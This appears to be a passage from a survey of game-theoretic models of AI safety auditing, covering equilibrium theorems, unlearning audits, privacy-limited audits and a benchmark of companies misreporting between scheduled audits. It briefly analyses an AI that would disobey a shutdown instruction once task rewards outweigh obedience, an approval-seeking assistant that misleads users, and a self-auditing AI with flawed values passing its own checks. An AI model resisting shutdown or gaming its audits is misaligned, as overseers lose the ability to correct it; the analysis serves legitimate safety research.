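| Debreu, Fan and Glicksberg | Compact convex action sets; continuous, quasi-concave payoffs | Pure | A fine limited by bankruptcy |
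| Glicksberg | Compact action sets; continuous payoffs | Mixed | A pass mark |
| Dasgupta and Maskin | Jumps only on thin sets, with limits on their direction | Mixed | A fixed cost of starting to test |
| Reny | Compact action sets; better-reply security | Mixed, or pure if payoffs are also quasi-concave | A suspension that hits every developer at once |

The last row depends on the exact wording of a rule. Suppose a regulator suspends all releases unless the industry's total safety effort is more than 1. At a total of exactly 1, every developer's payoff drops at once. Each developer would like the total to be just above 1, but there is no smallest number above 1. If the rule instead says "at least 1", a total of exactly 1 is enough, and the problem doesn't arise.

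### A sharp audit rule and a smooth one

All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a modeller whose game violates one can either look for an equilibrium directly or change the game until a theorem applies. The following invented example shows how changing the game can affect a prediction.

Two developers each choose a safety effort x between 0 and 1, at a cost of 20x. An auditor examines whichever developer made less effort, and that developer loses 10. If the efforts are equal, the auditor flips a coin.

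This game has no pure equilibrium. If the efforts are equal and below 1, either developer can escape the audit by raising its effort slightly, which saves 5 on average and costs almost nothing. If both efforts are 1, either developer does better by dropping to 0 and accepting the audit. If the efforts differ, the safer developer gains by cutting its effort slightly, because it can do so and still be the safer one.

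In the mixed equilibrium, each developer draws its effort uniformly from 0 to 0.5, so the average effort is 0.25. The rival's effort exceeds x with probability 1 − 2x, so a developer that chooses x loses 20x + 10(1 − 2x) = 10 for any x in that range. Effort above 0.5 raises the loss above 10 and brings no further benefit. Payoffs jump only at ties, and their sum, −20x − 20y − 10, where y is the rival's effort, is continuous. A modeller could therefore have used Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem to show in advance that a mixed equilibrium exists. There is no pure equilibrium because each developer's payoff has two peaks. Against a rival at 0.3, a developer loses 10 with no effort, almost 16 with slightly less than 0.3, and only about 6 with slightly more than 0.3.

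Suppose a smooth rule replaces the sharp one, so that each developer's probability of an audit is proportional to exp(−4x), where x is its effort. If that probability is p, a little more effort reduces the expected loss from an audit at a rate of 10 × 4 × p(1 − p) per unit of effort. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, that rate is at most 10, while effort costs 20 per unit. Each developer therefore does best with zero effort, whatever its rival does, and the smooth game has a pure equilibrium in which neither makes any effort.

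If the steepness is k instead of 4, the benefit of extra effort is at most 2.5k, which exceeds 20 when k is above 8. Zero effort by both is no longer an equilibrium, because each would gain by doing slightly more than the other. No pure equilibrium remains, but the payoffs are still continuous, so Glicksberg's theorem guarantees a mixed one.

| Audit rule | Equilibrium efforts | Average effort |
|---|---|---|
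| Smooth, steepness 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth, steepness 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth, steepness 12 | 0 with probability 45%, about 0.21 otherwise | 0.12 |
| Sharp, effort in steps of 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, equally likely | 0.2 |
| Sharp, effort continuous | Anything from 0 to 0.5, equally likely | 0.25 |

A modeller who chose a steepness of 4 for convenience would conclude that competition to avoid audits produces no safety effort. But the steepness represents how reliably the auditor can tell which developer is safer, so its value should come from evidence about auditors. If one developer makes an effort of 0.25 and its rival makes none, the first developer has a 27% chance of being the one audited at a steepness of 4, and a 5% chance at 12. If a modeller only wants a game that a theorem covers, dividing effort into small steps is much safer than choosing a convenient steepness. Nash's theorem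 then applies, and with steps of 0.01 the average effort is 0.245, almost the same as in the continuous game.

The rule for ties can also change the result. If the auditor examines neither developer when their efforts are equal, every common effort from 0 to 0.5 is a pure equilibrium, including no effort by either. If it examines both, the payoffs violate Dasgupta and Maskin's condition on sums, but the uniform mixture is still an equilibrium because ties almost never happen under it. Leo Simon and William Zame (1990) proved a general existence theorem by letting the solution determine what happens where payoffs jump. Khan and colleagues object that where tie-breaking is an essential part of the rules, as it is in an auction, changing it means analysing a different game. This objection also applies when a regulator has published its selection rule.

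Khan and colleagues also think that the conditions in Reny's line of work assume away the jumps that matter. They prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if players may use a wider class of mixed strategies. Ordinary probabilities add up over infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events, but the probabilities in these strategies need to add up only over finitely many. Such a strategy can put all its probability on inspection rates above 20% but within any given distance of it, however small, which makes precise the idea of inspecting "just above 20%". No auditor could draw a rate from such a strategy, so it makes sense only as the limit of games with finitely many actions, which is also how Khan and colleagues justify it.

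### Auditing whether a model has forgotten

Some modellers construct the equilibrium of a particular game instead of relying on general theorems, as Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) do for audits of data deletion in *Governing AI Forgetting*. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) let people demand that a company delete their personal data. Erasing the data from storage does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it, and retraining a large model from scratch is too expensive. Machine unlearning instead adjusts the trained model to make it resemble one trained without the data.

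The developer chooses a number ε that measures how incomplete the unlearning is. For any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set may be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining would, plus a tiny allowance. The same bound must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. At ε = 0 the data has left no trace, and at ε = ∞ the developer has ignored the request. Stricter unlearning damages the model more. Lin and colleagues put the damage at L/ε, where L = Gη², η is the share of the training data to be deleted, and G summarises characteristics of the model.

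The auditor chooses how many tests to run, m, and each test costs c. Each test misses the leftover data with probability e^(−ε), and failing a single test counts as non-compliance, so the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−mε). A developer that fails pays a fine p and must redo the unlearning at a prescribed level, ε₀. The developer's payoff is the model's performance minus these expected penalties. The auditor's payoff includes the fines it collects, minus the cost of testing, and also rewards thorough deletion.

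Neither player sees the other's choice. Because a secret number of tests cannot influence ε, the auditor's concern for deletion has no effect on its decision, and it simply maximises p(1 − e^(−mε)) − cm. If ε is above c/p, the best number of tests satisfies

mε = ln(pε/c).

If P stands for p + L/ε₀, the developer's best response satisfies

mε = L/(Pε − L).

The two conditions cannot be solved for m and ε by a simple formula, but both give the product mε, which alone determines the chance of detection. Setting their right-hand sides equal leaves one equation in ε. As ε increases, ln(pε/c) rises and L/(Pε − L) falls, so they cross exactly once. This proves that the game has exactly one equilibrium, even though the auditor's set of actions has no upper limit and the theorems for compact sets therefore do not apply.

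The most surprising finding is that the auditor may need fewer tests when deletion requests rise. Thorough unlearning does more damage when more data must be deleted, so the developer raises ε, which makes leftover data easier to detect. The table gives solutions to the equation for a fine of 20, using the values in Lin and colleagues' simulations (G = 2,000, ε₀ = 0.1 and c = 1) and ignoring false alarms.

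| Share of data to delete | ε | Tests | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 5% | 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 7.2 | 70% |
| 25% | 0.18 | 7.1 | 72% |

Testing falls by only about 3% from its peak, which comes when roughly 4.6% of the data must be deleted. At a fine of 30 it falls by about 11%, and at a fine of 10 it never falls. Deletion gets steadily worse throughout. The auditor's choice is optimal only in that it brings in the most money after costs, given what the developer does, and it is a poor guide to how well the law protects the people who asked for deletion.

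Lin and colleagues see support for their finding in the EU, where fines are mild and some countries have stepped up audits, and in China, where fines are steep and rules issued in 2025 require fewer audits. This evidence is weak because it covers only two jurisdictions and the high volume of requests in China is expected rather than observed. They also say that EU requests have fallen to a low level since 2022, but then describe audits there as a response to rising requests.

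Lin and colleagues then let the auditor announce the number of tests in advance. The auditor's overall payoff is always higher than with secret testing, as expected, since it could always announce the number it would have chosen in secret. But if it cares enough about net revenue, it announces fewer tests than it would run in secret, and the developer deletes less thoroughly. In the simulations both players gain from the announcement, which they call a win-win. The people whose data is at stake are not players, so their losses count only through the auditor's concern for deletion.

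Adding a small fixed cost for each audit would leave the game without a pure equilibrium. At a deletion share of 5%, the auditor's fines exceed the cost of its tests by about 5.5. Suppose that opening an audit also costs 8, however many tests the auditor runs. Auditing then loses money at the old equilibrium, so the auditor stays away. But a developer that expects no audit ignores every deletion request, and even a brief audit of that developer would almost certainly earn the fine of 20, so the auditor would choose to audit.

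### What the auditor has to know

The auditor in this model needs G and η to calculate its equilibrium strategy. Lin and colleagues suggest that it could learn G from the model registries required by the EU's AI Act and η through its investigative powers under the GDPR. Learning η seems plausible, because the developer can count deletion requests and the auditor can demand the count. Learning G is harder. Its formula combines the number of parameters with measures of how the training loss curves, including the strong convexity constant λ. The loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex, so the formula gives no value for the models that matter most. Even where λ exists, G depends on 1/λ³, so an auditor that overestimates λ by a factor of two underestimates G by a factor of eight.

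Lin and colleagues acknowledge that G is hard to obtain. They estimated it by fitting the formula to experiments with a classifier of 7,850 parameters, trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The classifier's performance improved as ε rose, which supports the general shape of the trade-off, but the experiments don't show what G would be for a frontier model.

An auditor that underestimates G may run close to the right number of tests but badly overestimate how well the developer has deleted the data. Suppose 2% of the data must be deleted and the auditor believes that G is 2,000 when it is really 16,000. It runs 6.2 tests instead of 7.3. It expects an ε of 0.08, but a developer that anticipates 6.2 tests chooses about 0.16. The auditor might learn of its mistake from an unexpectedly high failure rate, but only after many audits.

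The assumption that tests are independent probably matters more. Lin and colleagues adopt it to keep their game solvable, and note that tests of the same model may share errors. At ε = 0.14, seven or so independent tests detect leftover data 64% of the time. If the tests all make the same errors, running seven is no better than running one, and they detect it only 13% of the time. Repeating tests also makes false alarms more likely. If each test wrongly fails a perfectly cleaned model 5% of the time, the model has a 30% chance of failing at least one of seven independent tests.

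The penalty is also smooth. The law would presumably set a standard such as ε₀ and fine only developers that miss it. In the model, a developer with any ε above zero may fail a test and pay the full fine, even if it deleted more thoroughly than ε₀ requires. Because the penalty doesn't jump at ε₀, a developer has no special reason to aim for exactly that standard, although real companies often do.

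### Catastrophes beyond any trade-off

The theorems above all assume that payoffs are real numbers. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, meaning that enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to more than any other number. For a developer with such payoffs, enough extra profit outweighs any catastrophe, and any given profit is worth a small enough chance of catastrophe.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, examine this problem for an AI system that may be told to shut down before it has finished its work. Suppose obeying is worth 10 to the system and each completed task is worth 1. With eleven tasks left, the system gains more by disobeying, and any finite reward for obedience is outweighed once enough tasks remain. An infinite reward also fails, because infinity plus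 1 equals infinity plus 2, so the system cannot tell a good way of doing its tasks from a bad one.

They propose lexicographic payoffs, under which the system first compares two options by whether they obey the instruction and considers the tasks only if the options tie. This works because the system can obey a shutdown instruction with certainty. By contrast, a strict priority on never killing anyone might forbid driving altogether, since every trip carries some risk. An AI developer could likewise give absolute priority to "never release before the required test", but giving it to "never risk a catastrophe" would probably forbid every release.

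Lexicographic payoffs can also leave a game without an equilibrium. This happens in the inspection game of the previous section if the inspector cares first about averting harm and uses the cost of inspecting only to break ties. If the developer violates with any positive probability, the inspector always inspects, so the developer is better off complying. But if the developer never violates, the inspector never inspects, so the developer is better off violating. No equilibrium exists, even in mixed strategies, although each player has only two actions. Nash's theorem does not apply because the inspector's payoffs are no longer single real numbers.

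With ordinary payoffs, the violation rate in that game was c/s, the cost of an inspection divided by the harm it averts. If the harm is a million times the cost, the developer violates once in a million releases, and the inspector still inspects 20% of the time. A very large finite harm therefore gives a usable prediction, which an absolute priority does not. Commitment also solves the problem, because an inspector that announces a rate of 21% and keeps to it deters every violation, however it values harm. A regulator that puts preventing a catastrophe above any cost therefore has a particularly strong reason to commit to a rate in advance.

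Finite payoffs may be more realistic for developers. A company can lose no more than it owns, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. This gap between private and public losses is a large part of the case for audits, and a model that gives the developer an infinite loss from catastrophe leaves it out.

### A machine-checked proof and its hypotheses

Computers can now check a proof line by line, which removes one source of error from models like these. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) uses the proof-checking program Lean for an evolutionary model, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population. The model describes a village with two genies, which stand for two kinds of AI assistant. One seeks approval and tries to make users believe that it has satisfied their requests. The other audits itself, scores each possible response for harm,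 and chooses the least harmful, which sometimes means refusing. Villagers compare experiences and switch to whichever genie seems better.

The self-auditing genie tends to take over once the share of villagers using it exceeds a tipping point, X*. For this to happen in time, the number of villagers who judge independently must exceed 1/(½ − X*), which is 10 if the tipping point is 40%. The number must also stay below a limit that depends on how long the village's resources last, because a new genie takes too long to overcome the initial resistance in a large population.

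Lewis-Sandy lists three hypotheses that the Lean proofs retain. One concerns a refinement that the main results do not use. Another is a set of smoothness conditions, which the general theorem assumes and which Lewis-Sandy did not fully derive for this particular model. The third carries much more weight. Let D(X) be the average perceived advantage of the self-auditing genie when a share X of the villagers use it. With N villagers, a single user of the self-auditing genie is more likely to convert the whole village than a single user of the other genie would be if

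D(1/N) + D(2/N) + … + D((N − 1)/N) > 0.

The retained hypothesis is that D(X) + D(1 − X) is never negative. If we pair the first term of the sum with the last, the second with the second-last and so on, then no pair has a negative total under this hypothesis. The conclusion follows if just one pair is positive. The hypothesis is therefore very close to the result, so it matters when it holds. Lewis-Sandy tested it with four types of distribution for how much shared experience villagers need before they accept evidence about a genie. It held for many communities if villagers' testimony corrected the approval-seeking genie's exaggerations much more strongly than villagers underrated the self-auditing genie, but for almost none when the two effects were equally strong.

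Lean also cannot check whether the model describes real users. Lewis-Sandy assumes, for instance, that the village's memory of harm never fades, and that villagers respond only to how many others use a genie, regardless of how much those others have learned about it.

The model's most worrying result is that a self-auditing genie with the wrong values can become permanent. If its audit gives too little weight to a kind of harm the village cares about, it can pass all its own audits while making the village worse off. Lewis-Sandy finds that such a genie wins only if it is substantially more useful to individuals than its rival, and that the village cannot then switch back to the rival. This is partly because villagers switch only by copying one another, so once everyone uses the same genie, there is no user of the other to copy. Lewis-Sandy adds occasional spontaneous trials of the self-auditing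 genie when everyone uses the approval-seeking one, because otherwise the self-auditing genie could never gain its first users. The model has no such trials in the other direction. Adding them would make a return possible, though perhaps very slow.

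## An audit that sees some harms less clearly than others

Lewis-Sandy's self-auditing genie can pass every audit and still do harm, because its audit gives some harms too little weight. An outside auditor with the right weights has a similar problem if it can measure some harms well and others badly. A developer that knows which harms the audit measures well has a reason to work on reducing those and neglect the rest.

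*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces this idea to the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that people put too much effort into tasks that can be measured. Brundage and colleagues include a version of the idea in their glossary as Goodhart's law: when a metric becomes a compliance target, companies pursue the metric instead of the outcome it was meant to capture.

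In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) call it proxy compliance when a company meets the visible standard but does too little about the harm itself. In a separate model from the same year, they study an auditor whose blind spots come from protecting people's privacy.

### Noise, visibility and the developer's choice

Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset by adding random noise to any statistic computed from it. The noise must be large enough that every possible result is almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. A number ε limits how much these likelihoods can differ, through the same kind of e^ε bound as in the unlearning model. A smaller ε means stronger protection and more noise.

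For a simple count of people, a standard privacy method produces an average error of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the count is off by about 10 people on average, which is 0.1 percentage points in a group of 10,000 but 10 percentage points in a group of 100. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) also notes that privacy noise affects smaller groups more. Harms to minorities are therefore likely to be among the hardest to measure.

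Each additional statistic about the same people reveals a little more about them, and the values of ε add up. The auditor therefore has a limited privacy budget to divide among the harms it wants to measure. It also has limited capacity to follow up on what it finds. In the model, it announces in advance how it will divide both among the harms, and it keeps to that plan. Each harm receives a share π of the follow-up capacity and an amount ε of the privacy budget. The function α(ε) represents how clearly the harm shows through the noise, from 0 with no privacy budget to almost 1 with a very large one. The harm's visibility is v = π × α(ε).

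The developer then chooses how much mitigation, m, to devote to each harm. Mitigation reduces the harm to g(m) and costs c(m). The developer minimises the sum, over all harms, of

v × g(m) + c(m),

and can spend at most B on mitigation in total. The first term is the remaining harm that the audit exposes. Harm that stays hidden costs the developer nothing.

At the developer's best response, every harm that gets some mitigation satisfies the first-order condition

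v × |g′(m)| = (1 + λ) × c′(m),

where g′ and c′ are the changes in harm and cost from a little more mitigation. The developer mitigates each harm until the exposed harm it would avoid by doing slightly more is worth no more than the extra cost. The number λ is zero if the developer has money left over. If it has spent all of B, λ is usually positive, because any extra spending on one harm has to come out of the spending on another. A higher v raises the left-hand side, so the developer does more about a harm when it becomes more visible.

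The auditor wants to minimise the observability gap, which is the sum over all harms of

w × (1 − v) × g(m),

where the welfare weight w represents how much the harm matters to society. The two researchers warn that this gap is a score for comparing audit designs and not an amount of undetected harm. An extreme case shows why. If the auditor divides its follow-up capacity equally among 20 harms, no v can exceed 5%. The formula then counts at least 95% of the remaining harm as undetected, even if there is no noise at all.

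### How mitigation moves

Suppose two harms would each reach 20 without mitigation. Mitigation of m reduces a harm to 20e^(−m) and costs m²/2, and the developer can spend 1 in total. The first harm has a visibility of 0.4 and the second 0.1, and both have a welfare weight of 1. These numbers are invented, but the formulas have the same form as those in the researchers' simulations.

| | Developer ignores the audit and splits its spending equally | Developer responds to the audit |
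|---|---|---|
| Mitigation of the visible harm | 1 | 1.27 |
| Mitigation of the hidden harm | 1 | 0.62 |
| Visible harm remaining | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| Hidden harm remaining | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| Observability gap | 11.0 | 13.1 |
| Developer's loss | 4.68 | 4.32 |

The developer spends the same amount in both columns, but when it responds to the audit, total remaining harm rises from 14.7 to 16.4. An auditor that looked only at the visible harm would conclude that its audit was working well.

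The researchers' example has three harms. If the auditor divides its resources uniformly, the gap is 3.308 and the welfare-weighted residual harm, which counts all remaining harm whether or not the audit exposes it, is 4.191. An allocation that takes the welfare weights into account reduces the gap to 2.742 and the residual harm to 3.966. The gap falls by 0.566 (17%) and the harm by 0.225 (5%), so about 60% of the improvement in the gap comes from exposing more of the harm and only 40% from having less of it. Exposure has some value because someone can then act on the harm, but reading the 17% as a reduction in harm would overstate the benefit more than threefold.

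### When the response makes the gap worse

The paper's main theorem is that under naive audits, which divide resources equally or in proportion to the size of each harm, the gap is larger when the developer responds strategically than when it ignores the audit. This holds if the harms differ in visibility, the developer mitigates each at least partly, and the welfare weights do not rise and fall together with visibility.

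The condition on the weights matters because moving effort towards a visible harm is good if that harm is also the important one. If the visible harm in the two-harm example has a weight of 5 and the hidden one stays at 1, the developer makes the same choices as before, but its response now reduces the gap from 28.7 to 26.5. The response reduces the gap whenever the visible harm's weight is above about 2.9. An auditor can therefore use the developer's self-interest by making the most important harms the most visible.

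As stated, though, the theorem is too strong, because it compares the strategic developer with any developer that ignores the audit. A developer that spends its whole budget on the visible harm out of habit also ignores the audit, but it produces a gap of 20.9 in the equal-weights example, compared with 13.1 for the strategic developer. The comparison makes sense only against a developer that spreads its effort sensibly.

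The condition on weights is also too weak when there are more than two harms. Take three harms like those in the example, with visibilities of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.10, weights of 5, 5.1 and 1, and a budget of 1.5. The second harm is slightly less visible than the first but slightly more important, so the weights don't quite rise and fall with visibility, and the condition is satisfied. The strategic response still lowers the gap from 59.0 to 55.1, because both important harms are much more visible than the third.

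The proof also assumes that less harm remains wherever visibility is higher. This can fail if a more visible harm was much larger to begin with. The researchers checked the assumption in their simulations and found that it failed under naive audits, which is the case the theorem is about. The gap was still larger under the strategic response every time. The simulations are good evidence that the effect is common under the conditions they covered, but they cannot show that it always occurs.

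### Dividing the privacy budget

An auditor should spend each additional bit of privacy budget on the harm where it would do the most good. That depends on the harm's weight, how much of it currently escapes the audit, how fast its visibility improves as the noise falls, and how readily the developer would respond. The researchers show that giving each harm a budget in proportion to its size is generally not the best policy, even though it sounds fair.

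They illustrate this with a total privacy budget of 2 and two harms of equal size and weight, where α is 1 − e^(−2ε) for the first and 1 − e^(−ε) for the second. They conclude that the first harm should get more than half the budget because it shows through the noise more easily, but their formulas imply the opposite. At ε = 1 for each, α is 86% for the first harm and only 63% for the second, and a little more budget raises α faster for the second. If the auditor splits its follow-up capacity equally, the best division is roughly 0.9 for the first harm and 1.1 for the second. The best division also depends on the size of the budget. With a total of only 0.2, most of it should go to the first harm, because the second would remain nearly invisible whatever the auditor did.

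To find a good division in larger cases, the researchers wrote an algorithm that starts from some division, calculates the developer's response, adjusts the division to reduce the gap and repeats. They tested it and the simpler rules on randomly generated cases with 5 or 10 harms, in 8,000 evaluations overall. With privacy budgets of 0.5 or more and a fully strategic developer, the algorithm's gap was 5–14% lower than under a uniform division when all harms had equal welfare weights, and 20–44% lower when the weights were unequal. In the unequal cases, it was also 13–20% lower than under the simple rule of dividing everything in proportion to the welfare weights. An auditor that knows only which harms matter most could therefore get part of the benefit without the algorithm.

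These tests favour the algorithm because they judge it by the same score it minimises, and the developer it faces behaves exactly as modelled. All the reported runs use one type of cost function and one type of harm reduction. The researchers say it is still an open question whether real developers respond strategically to such audits. At a privacy budget of 0.1, the limit on what any allocation could achieve was already apparent. As the budget approaches zero, so does every harm's visibility, and a developer that cares only about exposed harm stops mitigating altogether.

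The algorithm also requires the developer's mitigation costs, how well its mitigation works and how much it can spend. Few regulators have that information, and the researchers suggest developing simpler rules.

### What strict convexity secures

The model assumes that the developer's loss is strictly convex, so its graph is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The developer therefore has exactly one best response to each announced policy. The assumption holds if each additional unit of mitigation removes less harm than the last, or costs more.

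Without that assumption, the auditor may be unable to predict the effect of its policy. Suppose a unit of mitigation always costs the same and always removes one unit of either harm. If both harms are equally visible, the developer does equally well with any division of its effort, but the gap may depend heavily on which division it picks. If one harm becomes slightly more visible, the developer puts all its effort into reducing that one.

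Mathematicians call a problem like the auditor's a bilevel problem, because one optimisation sits inside another. According to *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2026), it reduces to a single level if the developer always has a unique best response. Otherwise it is not well-posed, and the modeller needs a rule for breaking ties between best responses. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) explains that a rule that breaks ties in the auditor's favour is easier to work with, while one that breaks them against the auditor, like that of Das and colleagues, needs stronger conditions to guarantee that a best policy exists.

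Strict convexity therefore makes the auditor's problem well defined and lets the researchers replace the developer's whole decision with its first-order condition. The auditor's problem may still have several local optima, so the algorithm tries five random starting points. But the assumption rules out safeguards that work only when complete, as some filters do. A developer choosing among such safeguards may protect fully against one harm and ignore another, and a small change in the audit could reverse its choice.

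### Relaxing the other assumptions

The researchers say their theorem about the gap still holds under repeated audits, concealment and imperfect reasoning, although their algorithm's allocation may no longer be the best. The proof does not cover these cases, because it starts from the exact first-order condition for a developer that can only mitigate.

The researchers also assume, for tractability, that visibility depends on the noise but not on how much harm remains. This is a poor approximation. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects a harm as large as one standard deviation of the noise 26% of the time, but one three times as large 91% of the time. In the simulations, the remaining harm typically differed from the level used to set visibility by about as much as that level itself. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is a modelling choice rather than a small adjustment.

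If visibility grows with the harm, a harm that the developer ignores becomes easier to detect, which partly corrects the neglect. The auditor could then use less of its privacy budget on large harms and more on small but serious ones. But the developer would also have little reason to keep reducing a harm once it is hard to detect. Cutting a harm from three standard deviations to one, for example, removes two-thirds of the harm but about 90% of the harm that the test exposes. The developer's loss may then no longer be convex, in which case the developer could have more than one best response.

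Tampering could change the advice more. In the privacy model, the developer can reduce a harm but cannot interfere with the data the auditor receives. Suppose the developer in the two-harm example finds a cheap way to lower the visibility of the more visible harm from 0.4 to 0.1. It then cuts its mitigation of that harm from 1.27 to 0.85 and leaves part of its budget unspent. The gap rises from 13.1 to 15.3. The developer gains most from concealing the harms that the audit detects best, so an auditor that relies on the developer's own records should secure independent access before fine-tuning its privacy budget. A developer with influence over the privacy rules would also have a reason to ask for the most noise on the harms it most wants to hide.

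Burnat and Davidson model this problem in their work on proxy compliance. The developer decides how auditable its system is, and a business customer decides how closely to monitor it. In their numerical example, harm has a 60% probability without mitigation. If customers find it very hard to switch suppliers and there is no independent audit, the developer reduces this to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, because customers who can leave have more reason to monitor. Adding a strong independent audit lowers it to zero. The values are illustrative, and the example assumes a powerful audit in the last case, but the order of the results supports putting access first.

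They also consider liability for harmful outcomes that doesn't depend on evidence controlled by the developer. Adding such liability to the privacy model would make hidden harm costly too. If it had the same effect as adding 0.2 to both visibilities in the two-harm example, the developer's incentive to mitigate would be twice as strong for the visible harm as for the hidden one, instead of four times as strong. Liability could therefore reduce the distortion even if the auditor's measurements didn't improve.

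The proof also assumes that the developer finds its exact best response. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) warns that a policy designed for a perfectly rational follower may give the leader a much worse result if the follower responds even slightly suboptimally. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) finds that, in almost all the games it covers, a leader's optimal commitment is stable if and only if it is a pure strategy. Strict convexity gives the privacy model some protection, because a developer whose loss is close to the minimum must also have chosen a mitigation fairly close to its best one.

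A developer might not bother to optimise. In the two-harm example, ignoring the audit raises the developer's loss by only 8%, from 4.32 to 4.68, and a company with other priorities might not reorganise its safety team for that. The researchers also simulated developers that start from an equal split and take 50 small steps towards the best response. The algorithm still reduced the gap, but by less. With such developers, an auditor gains less from elaborate planning, and a simple allocation by welfare weight may be good enough.

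Finally, the model has only one round, which keeps it tractable but leaves out a drawback of repeated audits. If the auditor keeps drawing on the same people's data, all the audits must share one privacy budget. With α = 1 − e^(−ε) and a total budget of ε = 1, a single audit has an α of 63%, but each of five audits with equal shares of the budget has only 18%. The auditor could pool the five results if the harm stayed the same throughout, but pooling would be much less useful if the developer adjusted its behaviour between audits. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026), by the same researchers, simulates developers that do this.

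## Audits that repeat, and violations that change after detection

Repeating an audit changes a model's prediction when something carries over from one round to the next. Repetition does not change the prediction by itself. If a developer and an inspector play the one-round inspection game every year, repeating its equilibrium each year is also an equilibrium of the longer game, with the same rates of violation and inspection.

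Evidence can carry over from one audit to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor that checks 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and finds a fault in a checked control 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a particular fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three audits. Inspectors can also retain knowledge from earlier inspections. In the model of Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), an inspector learns from its inspections and stays vigilant because it needs the data, which lowers the violation rate and restores deterrence.

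Both results favour the auditor. But a faulty control stays in place until the next audit, whereas a developer can time its misreporting to avoid audits or change a violation after the auditor finds it.

### Twelve rounds of reports

In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson simulate a company that reports a figure between 0 and 1, such as an accuracy rate, in each of twelve rounds. These represent six years of the six-monthly reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires from the largest online platforms. The true figure, m, drifts slightly at random. The company reports a figure r, based on a sample of n people. In some rounds the auditor compares the report with the true figure, which it knows exactly, and flags the report if

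|r − m| > 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

The right-hand side is the usual 95% margin for sampling error. The auditor can also add a fixed allowance, which the main simulations set to zero. With an allowance of 0.05, the auditor would never flag a company that overstates its figure by 0.05.

The simulated company can misreport in five ways. The last column shows the average number of rounds, over 30 runs, before an auditor that checks every third round flags a report. A run without detection counts as 12 rounds.

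| Behaviour | What the company does | Rounds before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Reports the figure from two rounds earlier | 6.4 |
| Fixed bias | Adds 0.05 in every round | 2.0 |
| Picking the best measure | Makes five estimates and reports the highest | 2.7 |
| Shrinking the sample | When the true figure is below 0.40, cuts the sample from 1,000 to 100 and adds 0.05 | Never |
| Misreporting between audits | Adds 0.05 only in rounds that it knows the auditor will skip | Never |

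The auditor catches the fixed bias at its first audit, in the third round. The company keeps overstating its figure until the end, because detection in the benchmark carries no penalty and triggers no correction.

More audits also mean more false alarms. When Burnat and Davidson simulated an honest company with ordinary sampling error, an auditor that checked four rounds wrongly flagged it at least once in 17–20% of runs. A stricter threshold reduced this to at most 6.5%, but increased the time needed to detect a company that picks its best measure from 2.7 rounds to 4.2.

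### Small samples and wide tolerances

A company can hide a larger overstatement by shrinking its sample, because the auditor's tolerance widens as the sample size falls. At a reported figure of 0.5, the tolerance is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 0.031, for a sample of 1,000, and about 0.098 for a sample of 100. The auditor would flag an overstatement of 0.05 in the larger sample but accept it in the smaller one, even if it audited all twelve rounds. Heyes (1994) made a related point about environmental regulation, where a firm may be able to influence how much an inspection reveals.

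Burnat and Davidson also test a minimum sample size of 500. An auditor that flags any smaller sample catches this company at its first audit. If the company instead reports on exactly 500 people, the tolerance is 0.044, so the auditor still catches an overstatement of 0.05. It would miss an overstatement of 0.04, which it would catch in a sample of 1,000.

The disadvantage of a minimum is that the auditor also flags every honest company with fewer than 500 people to report on. Burnat and Davidson suggest looking at how a company's sample changes over time. A company whose sample suddenly falls from 1,000 to 100 looks suspicious, while one that has always had 100 users does not.

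The auditor could also pool reports instead of judging each one separately, since an honest company's sampling errors should partly cancel out over time. With four independent samples of 100 pooled, the tolerance would be about 0.049, just below the company's constant overstatement of 0.05. Because of ordinary sampling error, the pooled test would catch the company only about half the time, but judging each report separately never catches it.

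### Public and private schedules

A company that knows the audit schedule can report honestly when the auditor is coming and misreport otherwise. In one version of the benchmark, the auditor picks four of the twelve rounds at random and then publishes its choice. The company overstates its figure in the other eight rounds, and the auditor never detects it. Random selection doesn't help here because the company learns which rounds were picked before it reports, like the developer in the first section that could see whether the auditor was coming.

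Burnat and Davidson then keep the draw private, so the company knows only that there will be four audits. They test two simple strategies in place of the schedule-aware one. A company that overstates its figure in every round is detected in all 30 runs, after 1.3 rounds on average. A company that guesses four audit rounds, reports honestly in those and misreports in the rest is also detected in every run, after 2.1 rounds on average.

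Secrecy takes away the company's safe option, but the speed of detection depends on how often the company chooses to misreport, so these results show less about secrecy than they appear to. The auditor catches the constant misreporter after 1.3 rounds even when the schedule is public, because that company ignores the schedule. The guesser escapes only if it guesses all four audit rounds correctly, a 1 in 495 chance. A company that misreported in just one round would escape two times out of three.

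A public schedule also undermines an auditor that responds to suspicion. One policy in the benchmark starts with two audits and adds more after finding a large gap. A company that knows when those two audits will happen reports honestly on both dates, so the extra audits never happen. It can misreport in ten rounds, compared with eight under the ordinary four-audit schedule.

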